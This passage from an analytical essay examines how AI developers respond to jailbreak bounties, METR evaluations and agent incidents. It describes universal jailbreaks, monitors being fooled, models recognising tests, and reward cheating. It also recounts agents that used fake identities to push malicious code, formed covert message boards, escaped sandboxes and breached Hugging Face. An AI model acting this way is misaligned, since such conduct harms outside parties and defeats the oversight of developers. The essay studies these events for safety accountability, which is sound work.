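The dispute did change some of Anthropic's procedures. Anthropic pointed out that there was no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity, and it opened a program on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale. The four criteria are how much capability the attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could weaponize the jailbreak, and how easy it is to discover (Quartz, 2026). Such a scale would at least let a developer show that it had set its rating rule before it received the finding.

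### What the bounties have paid for

Developers have run their largest safety bounties on one narrow type of flaw, the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of a set of forbidden questions. They worry about these because they expect that an amateur trying to build a biological or chemical weapon would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. The main programs are these:

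| Program | Test | Top reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype safeguards, results in February 2025 | Ten questions on weapons | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demo, February 2025 | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 | Four people passed, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, invited researchers, from May 2025 | Jailbreaks of its weapons safeguards, later eight biological questions | $25,000, later $45,000 | Some jailbreaks, most of them fixed by early 2026 |
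| OpenAI, biology bounties, from July 2025 | Five or ten questions, depending on the model | $25,000, later $50,000 | None announced when OpenAI raised the reward |

Anthropic (2025) used the May program to test unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's series began with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered only ChatGPT agent. For the next model, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to clear all ten questions and $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had only five questions and covered only the desktop version of Codex. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the series a permanent private program and doubled the reward, but did not say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

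OpenAI's older bounty for ordinary security flaws rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is nearly 12 a month, so OpenAI can clearly receive and pay for many outside reports. But those reports concern the security of its products, so they are little help in judging how it treats evidence about a model's behavior.

Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers is the best-documented change to a safeguard. After further adversarial testing exposed two broad weaknesses, Anthropic replaced separate checks on questions and answers with a single check that judges them together, which cut successful attacks by more than half. In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against the redesigned system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

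### What an unclaimed bounty proves

A system may be breakable even if nobody claims the bounty for breaking it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get one jailbreak past a prototype, and nobody won the $15,000. Anthropic then put an updated version online for a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day demo would have ended with another unclaimed bounty. Four people got through them all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

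The two results are less contradictory than they look. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the demo and found one clearly universal jailbreak. If such finds occur at random at that rate, a prototype exactly as breakable as the demo would yield an average of 0.81 in its 3,000-hour bounty, with about a 44% chance (e^−0.81) of yielding none.

Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that the prototype was that breakable or that nobody could break it. An unclaimed bounty is 44% likely in the first case and certain in the second, so the chance that the prototype is breakable falls from 50% to 31%. That is a real update, but a modest one for 3,000 hours of work. The same reasoning applies to the redesigned classifiers. At the demo's rate, 1,700 hours would turn up no universal jailbreak 63% of the time. (The sharp fall in successful attacks is better evidence that the redesign worked.)

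Total hours also overstate the effort, because a hundred people who each give up after a day don't test a system as thoroughly as one expert who persists for months. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four people who beat the demo each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Participants in the earlier bounty spent an average of about 16 hours. Some certainly spent far more, but most participants probably stopped well short of the time those four needed.

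Money affects how long people persist. Anthropic calculated that its top reward, by then $26,000, came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours, but only a winner earns that. Spread over the 3,700 hours that all participants spent on the demo, the reward comes to about $7 an hour. The best participants can expect to do much better than that, but the reward may not keep many others trying, and someone with a working jailbreak might get more for it on the black market. Anthropic watches for such sales and has said it would consider paying more if it found them.

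A bounty's results also depend on how it defines success. Willison (2025) was disappointed that the prototype bounty counted only a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, because one that worked on some of them would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic's later program pays smaller amounts for partial success. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for AI flaws, counts every technique in its catalog that works at all. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although it had to cut the Fable 5 test short when Anthropic suspended access. A model can therefore have 11 working jailbreaks but no universal one. The decline is encouraging, but it covers only known techniques, which are the easiest for a developer to train against.

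The demo was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in real use it could have responded to suspicious activity. However, the classifiers it deployed later were smaller than the ones in the demo, and it warned that they might be less robust. In May 2025, it concluded that the safeguards substantially increased the time and skill an attacker needs. The evidence supports that conclusion much better than it would support calling the safeguards unbreakable.

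### A forecast that Anthropic checked

Anthropic's safeguards report also includes a rare numerical forecast that later flaw reports could contradict. In May 2025 the company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It planned to deal with many jailbreaks in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, and allowed weeks or months for attacks that required new defenses.

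In a risk report from early 2026, Anthropic compared the forecast with what had happened. It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become publicly available since the safeguards went live, which was better than it had predicted. But it had learned of some privately through the bounty and outside testers, and those "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had fixed all but the most recent.

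These findings have opposite effects on the forecast, because exposure depends on both how often jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. As a hypothetical example, if a new public jailbreak appeared every 50 days and took 5 days to fix, the system would be exposed one day in ten. If the fix took 25 days, it would be exposed half the time. Anthropic did not publish a new figure. It concluded that such jailbreaks were rare and that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known biological and chemical weapons was "very low but not negligible". It promised to revisit repair times in its next report.

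The absence of public jailbreaks is also weaker evidence when the search for them is less thorough. Anthropic pays firms to watch the open and dark web, but acknowledges that they may not be reaching the places where people trade jailbreaks. In 2025 it also planned to scan past conversations with more powerful classifiers, partly to measure how often people were discovering jailbreaks. By early 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results weren't actionable enough. That may have been a sensible use of staff, but it weakened one of the few checks that could have shown the forecast to be too optimistic.

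The risk report still comes closer than any other bounty record to showing a developer testing a belief. Anthropic wrote down an expectation, compared it with outsiders' reports, and admitted where it had fallen short.

### How long developers take to respond

Hardly anyone has published response times that an outsider could compare across companies. Piao and colleagues cite a case in which Boucher and colleagues reported the same flaw to the makers of several commercial language-processing systems. Boucher and colleagues received little response, and most of the makers did not fix the flaw at the time. These systems were an older type of product, so the case doesn't show how the same companies would respond now.

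In Anthropic's tests, training a new classifier on variations of a reported jailbreak took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. The method cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. When a fix of this kind takes much longer than planned, the delay probably comes from something other than training, perhaps a flaw that requires a new type of defense or the need to weigh the fix against the harmless requests it would block. In the same test, false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

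### Legal protection for researchers

People who look for flaws often have to break a developer's terms, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre and colleagues consider a safe harbor essential, meaning a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. US copyright law already exempts some security research, and many disclosure policies offer some protection. But Piao and colleagues cite earlier work in which academics who reported software flaws met inconsistent procedures and even hostility. People who expect such treatment may keep quiet or post the flaw on social media, and the developer then learns about it late or at the same time as everyone else.

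One reasonable worry about letting anyone test a model is that the developer will get too many low-quality reports. Anthropic kept its May 2025 bounty invite-only to give participants timely feedback, and OpenAI's 50% rule presumably serves a similar purpose. But this worry mainly justifies limiting who gets paid and who gets a detailed answer. A company can still promise not to sue researchers, even if it doesn't commit to reading every report within a week.

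Misuse is the more serious worry, because someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to have been testing the safeguards. Anthropic's biology bounty addresses this by approving participants, giving them special accounts that the company can monitor, and letting them test only the eight questions provided. These rules suit the bounty's purpose, but they make it a bad way to learn about anything unexpected, because participants can't use it to investigate other questions. Protecting anyone who follows certain rules, such as reporting promptly and taking no more data than necessary, would cover more people than protecting only those invited. But a developer can't waive criminal law, and even possessing the evidence may be illegal if it is child sexual abuse material.

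Participants in both companies' biology bounties also have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Some secrecy is clearly right, because nobody should publish a working method of getting help with a biological weapon. But secrecy also reduces the pressure on developers to fix flaws. Research on ordinary software, cited by Longpre and colleagues, found that disclosure made companies release patches much faster. Developers could restore some of that pressure by publishing the number of valid reports and the median time to a fix, neither of which would help an attacker much.

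## Independent evaluators

Bounty hunters mostly test what a company has already released to the public, and they report one flaw at a time. An independent evaluator can negotiate for better access and judge a developer's whole argument that a model is safe enough. The fullest public record of this is the set of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic repeatedly changed its argument in response to METR's criticism, but it did not change its estimate of the risk in the reviews where the versions before and after can be compared.

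### What evaluators can see

An evaluator who has only the public model can measure how that model behaves with its safeguards on, as any user could. An evaluator with access before release can report results while the developer can still act on them, though there is rarely much time. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

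Anthropic also let METR read the model's written reasoning. That helps only if the model writes down what it is really considering, and an evaluator can't establish this from the model alone, so the company has to explain how it trained the model. The company also has to tell evaluators how widely employees use the model, how much of its work is monitored, and what the monitors have caught. A developer's risk report depends on such facts, so an outsider without non-public information can check the report's logic but not its premises.

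### An answer that Anthropic corrected

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that Anthropic's models would act harmfully on their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by secretly sabotaging safety research. It concludes that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for the models in use in the summer of 2025.

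METR agreed after more than two months of questions and redrafting. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

One of the clearest records of a changed belief in the cases so far comes from an exchange between METR and Anthropic. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the models' written reasoning to look harmless. Such training matters because a model penalized for writing about cheating may learn to keep cheating without writing about it. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence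 that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Anthropic did not change its overall estimate. METR thought Claude Opus 4 too limited to pose much danger, so raising the estimate over this alone would have been odd. METR recommended avoiding such pressure and found Anthropic's suggested steps for future models promising. The problem evidently persisted, since *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August 2026 report, has a section on Anthropic exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

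METR also still objected that Opus 4 might recognize an evaluation without writing anything about it, and that Anthropic was too confident that this had not affected its alignment results.

### Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) centered on the same objection. Anthropic had concluded that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", and METR again agreed. But it doubted that Anthropic's artificial test scenarios would reveal much if the model could tell they were artificial, and it knew of some minor misbehavior that the scenarios had missed. In its own measurements, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Its other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, apart from a small staff survey.

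Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and sent METR a revised report on March 3, six days after receiving a draft of the review. METR then removed from the review two significant issues, six minor ones, and another that private correspondence had already mostly settled. One significant issue was that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic needed to say more clearly which abilities sabotage would require. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines.

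Anthropic also disclosed in the correspondence that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a secret side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. As a result, METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

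METR remained uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It also wrote that it was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR was therefore using deployment feedback to support a conclusion that Anthropic had reached mostly by other means.

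### Sixteen employees

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examined the staff survey more closely. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on the survey, which asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

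Three employees said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with all five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers, but by May it had learned that one of them never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR removed this issue from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

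A correct count would still have proved little. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 30% or 0.1%. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the ability out, and after its earlier experiments, METR was skeptical that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. Even ruling out full automation would not have ruled out the danger, because a model could greatly speed up AI research while humans still chose its direction.

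METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because of its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research.

When a developer gives an estimate in words, readers may also not see it change. If "very low" meant anything under 1%, a developer could double its estimate from 0.3% to 0.6% after reading a review and still publish "very low". METR asked that future surveys include options that could distinguish such cases, for example a chance below 1%.

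### When the estimate rose

Anthropic raised two of its risk estimates in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Changing a published risk estimate is the rarest kind of response in the cases so far.

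METR may have contributed to the change for misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which METR had been arguing since the previous October. But the report also covers stronger models, including Mythos 5, and their greater capability could explain the increase without outside feedback. The classifier gap is easier to interpret, because a safeguard that was weaker than Anthropic had thought is a direct reason to raise the rating.

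METR reviewed the August report after publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. The second review, in November, was part of a much deeper assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

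This disagreement is more awkward than the earlier ones because a company can answer a complaint about weak evidence by adding a paragraph, but it has to treat a threshold as either crossed or not. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, so part of the disagreement may be about where that threshold now is.

### Four companies and a right to leave

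From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report itself.

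METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against a company trying to find it or shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where the result was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case where an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

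The companies' monitors caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Since the models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, METR thought it would be very hard for them to do the same.

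Any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information, which could make serious problems look rarer than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 companies have a serious problem, and half of those leave to keep METR from publishing it, while all the others stay. Of the 90 companies that remain, 10 have the problem. A reader who takes them as typical will put the rate at 11% instead of 20%, and can't correct for this because nobody announces how many companies left.

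A right to withdraw tends to keep out bad news, though, so it weakens METR's reassuring findings much more than its worrying ones. METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment even though any participant could have withdrawn to avoid that finding, which is a reason to trust it more. The claim that agents could not sustain such a deployment against serious opposition deserves somewhat less confidence, at least for companies outside the four.

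There is little public evidence of how the companies responded. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments, for accuracy or to add information. METR's summary doesn't mention any safeguard or risk estimate that a participant changed. But OpenAI, at least, apparently thought this kind of exercise was worthwhile. METR had hoped to repeat the Anthropic exercise elsewhere, and METR's *Updates* for October record that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

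### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for the same project, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention: 18 from METR's own tests of the shared models, 24 from public documents and 2 that companies supplied anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its authority and used some deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

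None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is true of the 44 cases METR found, but partly because an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to be found. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed far more severe incidents or kept them to themselves.

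The catalogue also can't be used to rank developers. Twenty-one cases come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. The catalogue doesn't give a rate either, because METR picked the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating in its tests. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, graded the severity of the cases, including seven of its own. The catalogue is most useful to developers as a list of things to test for.

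### A British test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether seven models could solve a simulated hacking challenge. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped the evaluation within about an hour.

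AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

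The other five models had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each, which is too few to rule out similar misbehavior. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

AISI's design contributed to what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, though Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed. AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as capabilities grew. Evaluators, like developers, evidently have trouble keeping their beliefs up to date.

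AISI published its account on August 4, a week after the discovery. It has since tightened its network controls, and it promised monitoring that can stop a run in progress and better checks that a task is solvable. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed this incident together with three from the company's own cyber evaluations. Anthropic attributed them to poor operational security and to two faults in the models that it said it had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic therefore treated the incidents as serious examples of something it already believed, whereas AISI wrote that it had not anticipated such severity.

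The institute then replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced behavior.

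Developers can excuse almost any bad test result by saying that the model thought it was only a test. The result would be less worrying if the model sincerely believed this and had good reason to. Mythos 5's belief looks more like a rationalization for continuing, and a model that can rationalize this way in a test can presumably do it in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

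Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day in October and accepted that the model's unsanctioned actions had affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because of awareness of being tested. Anthropic can reasonably lower its estimate for the newer models if training explains the improvement, but if awareness does, the replays are not much evidence about how those models behave outside a test.

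### What Anthropic found while preparing for METR

The best example of an evaluator's influence comes from the start of an investigation. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cyber evaluations in which Claude had mistakenly had internet access, and found three where it had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

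Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. METR had not yet concluded anything, but having to hand over a complete record had led Anthropic to discover gaps in its own.

The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that METR reviewed in March. At the time of that review, METR was somewhat reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident. A break-in during a private evaluation doesn't contradict that, but it shows that a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence. Records of this one had been in the developer's own files for about seven months.

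### Influence before and after release

Evaluators who report before release have a few days to work, depend heavily on what the company provides, and often contribute a passage to the company's own system card. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February adds that models usually detect when they are being tested and behave better during the tests. An evaluator's findings could in principle stop a launch, but the developer can easily publish the assessment beside its own conclusion without changing that conclusion.

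After release, evaluators have had months to question Anthropic and a record of real use to compare with its claims. They obtained corrections, a revised argument and, in the break-in cases, a much larger search. But all of METR's reviews of risk reports covered models that Anthropic was already using or selling, so they could affect a launch only through the next model.

In these cases, evaluators got results by asking specific factual questions, such as how Anthropic had trained the reasoning, what one employee had answered, or which transcripts existed. A wrong answer to such a question is embarrassing and fairly easy to correct. METR also objected more broadly that tests reveal little about a model that recognizes them. Addressing that objection would have required new methods, and Anthropic still listed it as a limitation ten months later. Evaluators who want to change an estimate may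 do best to find the factual premise it depends on. METR has asked Anthropic to make this easier by stating which evidence would change its conclusion if that evidence turned out differently.

METR now prefers to assess a whole company at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so an assessment at release comes too late for some of the risks from internal use. It also misses what people learn from using the model after release.

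### Can outsiders trust the evaluators?

One objection is that an evaluator isn't independent if the company can edit or suppress its findings. METR publishes its terms, which have varied a good deal:

| METR's assessment | Non-public access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Full risk report, written answers, one independent staff interview | Review before publication; no changes |
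| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Full risk report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto; one issue reworded |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Supplementary document, including the survey questions | Redaction and veto; neither used |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models with reasoning, company information | Redaction and silent withdrawal; no approval of the public report |
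| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Unreleased model with reasoning, benchmark scores, interview | Anthropic could edit the summary |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Redaction and veto; minor wording changes |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose |

METR replies that Anthropic's vetting did not lead it to change its conclusions in any of the risk-report reviews, and that it is trying to limit companies to redacting secrets. November's terms are clearly better than March's, but an unused veto can still influence what an evaluator chooses to write. METR also acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies, a pressure that no contract would remove. In the four-company report, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly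 defensible nor particularly relevant". One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. A legal right of access, of the kind the European code points toward, would reduce this dependence more than a better contract would.

METR and AISI don't need money from the developers whose models they evaluate. METR did its Mythos 5.1 evaluation under an unpaid agreement and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and AISI is part of a government department. Donors may have their own interests, but a developer can't use payments to influence an evaluator it doesn't pay. Both evaluators still depend on developers for access to models without the usual safeguards.

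Because some evidence is confidential, readers have to take some of an evaluator's conclusions on trust. METR responds by reading the unredacted text and saying whether the missing parts matter. In 2025 it found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance, and persuaded the company to include a summary of some evidence about the models' relative capabilities. For Opus 4.6, METR examined five redactions, thought one was incompletely labeled, and found that the hidden material had little influence on its conclusions. The four-company report offers less assurance, because METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the risk.

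METR's conclusions also depend on what the companies told it. In 2025 METR could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for the computing power behind its models. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one employee about the company's answers, and that employee's account was consistent with them. With checks this limited, a developer determined to mislead METR would probably have succeeded.

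METR defends its short testing periods by saying that its tests only supplement other evidence. It had ten days with Mythos 5.1, but it also had Anthropic's data and what it had learned from the four-company assessment a few months earlier. This works reasonably well for capabilities, which tend to follow a trend, but much less well for a new kind of misbehavior, which nobody has measured before. Investigations after an incident can allow more time. For the investigation of the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks with the option to extend, and allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR.

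## Incidents noticed outside the company

In 2026 people outside OpenAI twice came across its agents in places where the company had not meant them to be. In July agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and in August researchers discovered that others had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI was still training these agents or testing them internally. The incidents therefore show how the company handles outside feedback about models it hasn't released, and are only indirect evidence of how it treats complaints about its products. (GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, went on public release that same week, but the copies involved were running in tests with reduced safeguards.)

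This kind of feedback is harder to get to the developer than a user's complaint. A ChatGPT user knows which company to write to, but someone who finds an unknown program running on a server may not know that it is an AI agent, let alone whose it is.

### Three warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI lets models in training and testing act inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what their code can reach. Many sandboxes have no internet access, and OpenAI doesn't intend agents on separate tasks to communicate. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents began leaving notes for one another on May 12 in an internal service meant for installing software. In the first note, an agent asked for a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. Some agents also reached the internet and told others how.

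OpenAI had three warnings of this before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
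- On July 5, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the service, OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found that the service had an administrator-level compromise. They rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

The leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Their repair made sense for a vulnerable piece of software, but closing one route would only delay agents that look for a way around any obstacle. The agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and they had a new message board later the same day.

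The warnings were much more informative together than separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that agents are working together to evade their restrictions, and that each warning is five times as likely if they are. One warning raises the chance to about 5%, which a busy engineer might ignore. All three raise it to about 56%, although this assumes the warnings were independent, which they weren't entirely. OpenAI as a company had the evidence by July 5, but apparently nobody with the authority to stop the tests had all of it.

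### From Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's

Between July 11 and July 13, agents taking the ExploitGym test compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, collected credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

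One of OpenAI's own security tools raised an alert on July 19 about unusual use of accounts connected with the internal service. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and said its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

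Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems six days before OpenAI noticed anything. OpenAI examined its own agents because of its own alert, not because of Hugging Face's public disclosure. It would presumably have stopped the tests even without the disclosure, since nobody had yet connected the two events.

The alert was partly luck, though. The agents set it off by attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI describes that attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, OpenAI might have learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face traced the server name back to OpenAI.

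The credentials showed OpenAI that its agents had gained access to another company's accounts. On July 20, a match with Hugging Face's records showed what the agents had probably done with that access. Hugging Face's announcement also made it much harder for OpenAI to stay silent. OpenAI went public two days after its alert, far faster than in the other two cases below, where no victim had gone public first. Those incidents were also less severe, so Hugging Face's announcement may not explain all of the difference.

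### What the two August reports concluded

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had been trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. It called this an unprecedented cyber incident. Five weeks later, on August 26, it published the technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gave much more attention to how the models had learned to behave this way.

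OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. These came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. In a training run that helped produce it, the model increasingly probed its environment for shortcuts. Some of these earned rewards, so training reinforced the behavior.

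The evidence about impossible tasks is particularly strong. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards. It had run these tests without the instructions, filters and automatic reviews used in its products, and without its monitors of written reasoning. In an evaluation it built afterwards, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about research inside OpenAI, where staff often run models without those protections.

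Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research ran a separate inquiry and published it the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% were instances of the internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They often recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the group. OpenAI's account quotes a few agents that refused.

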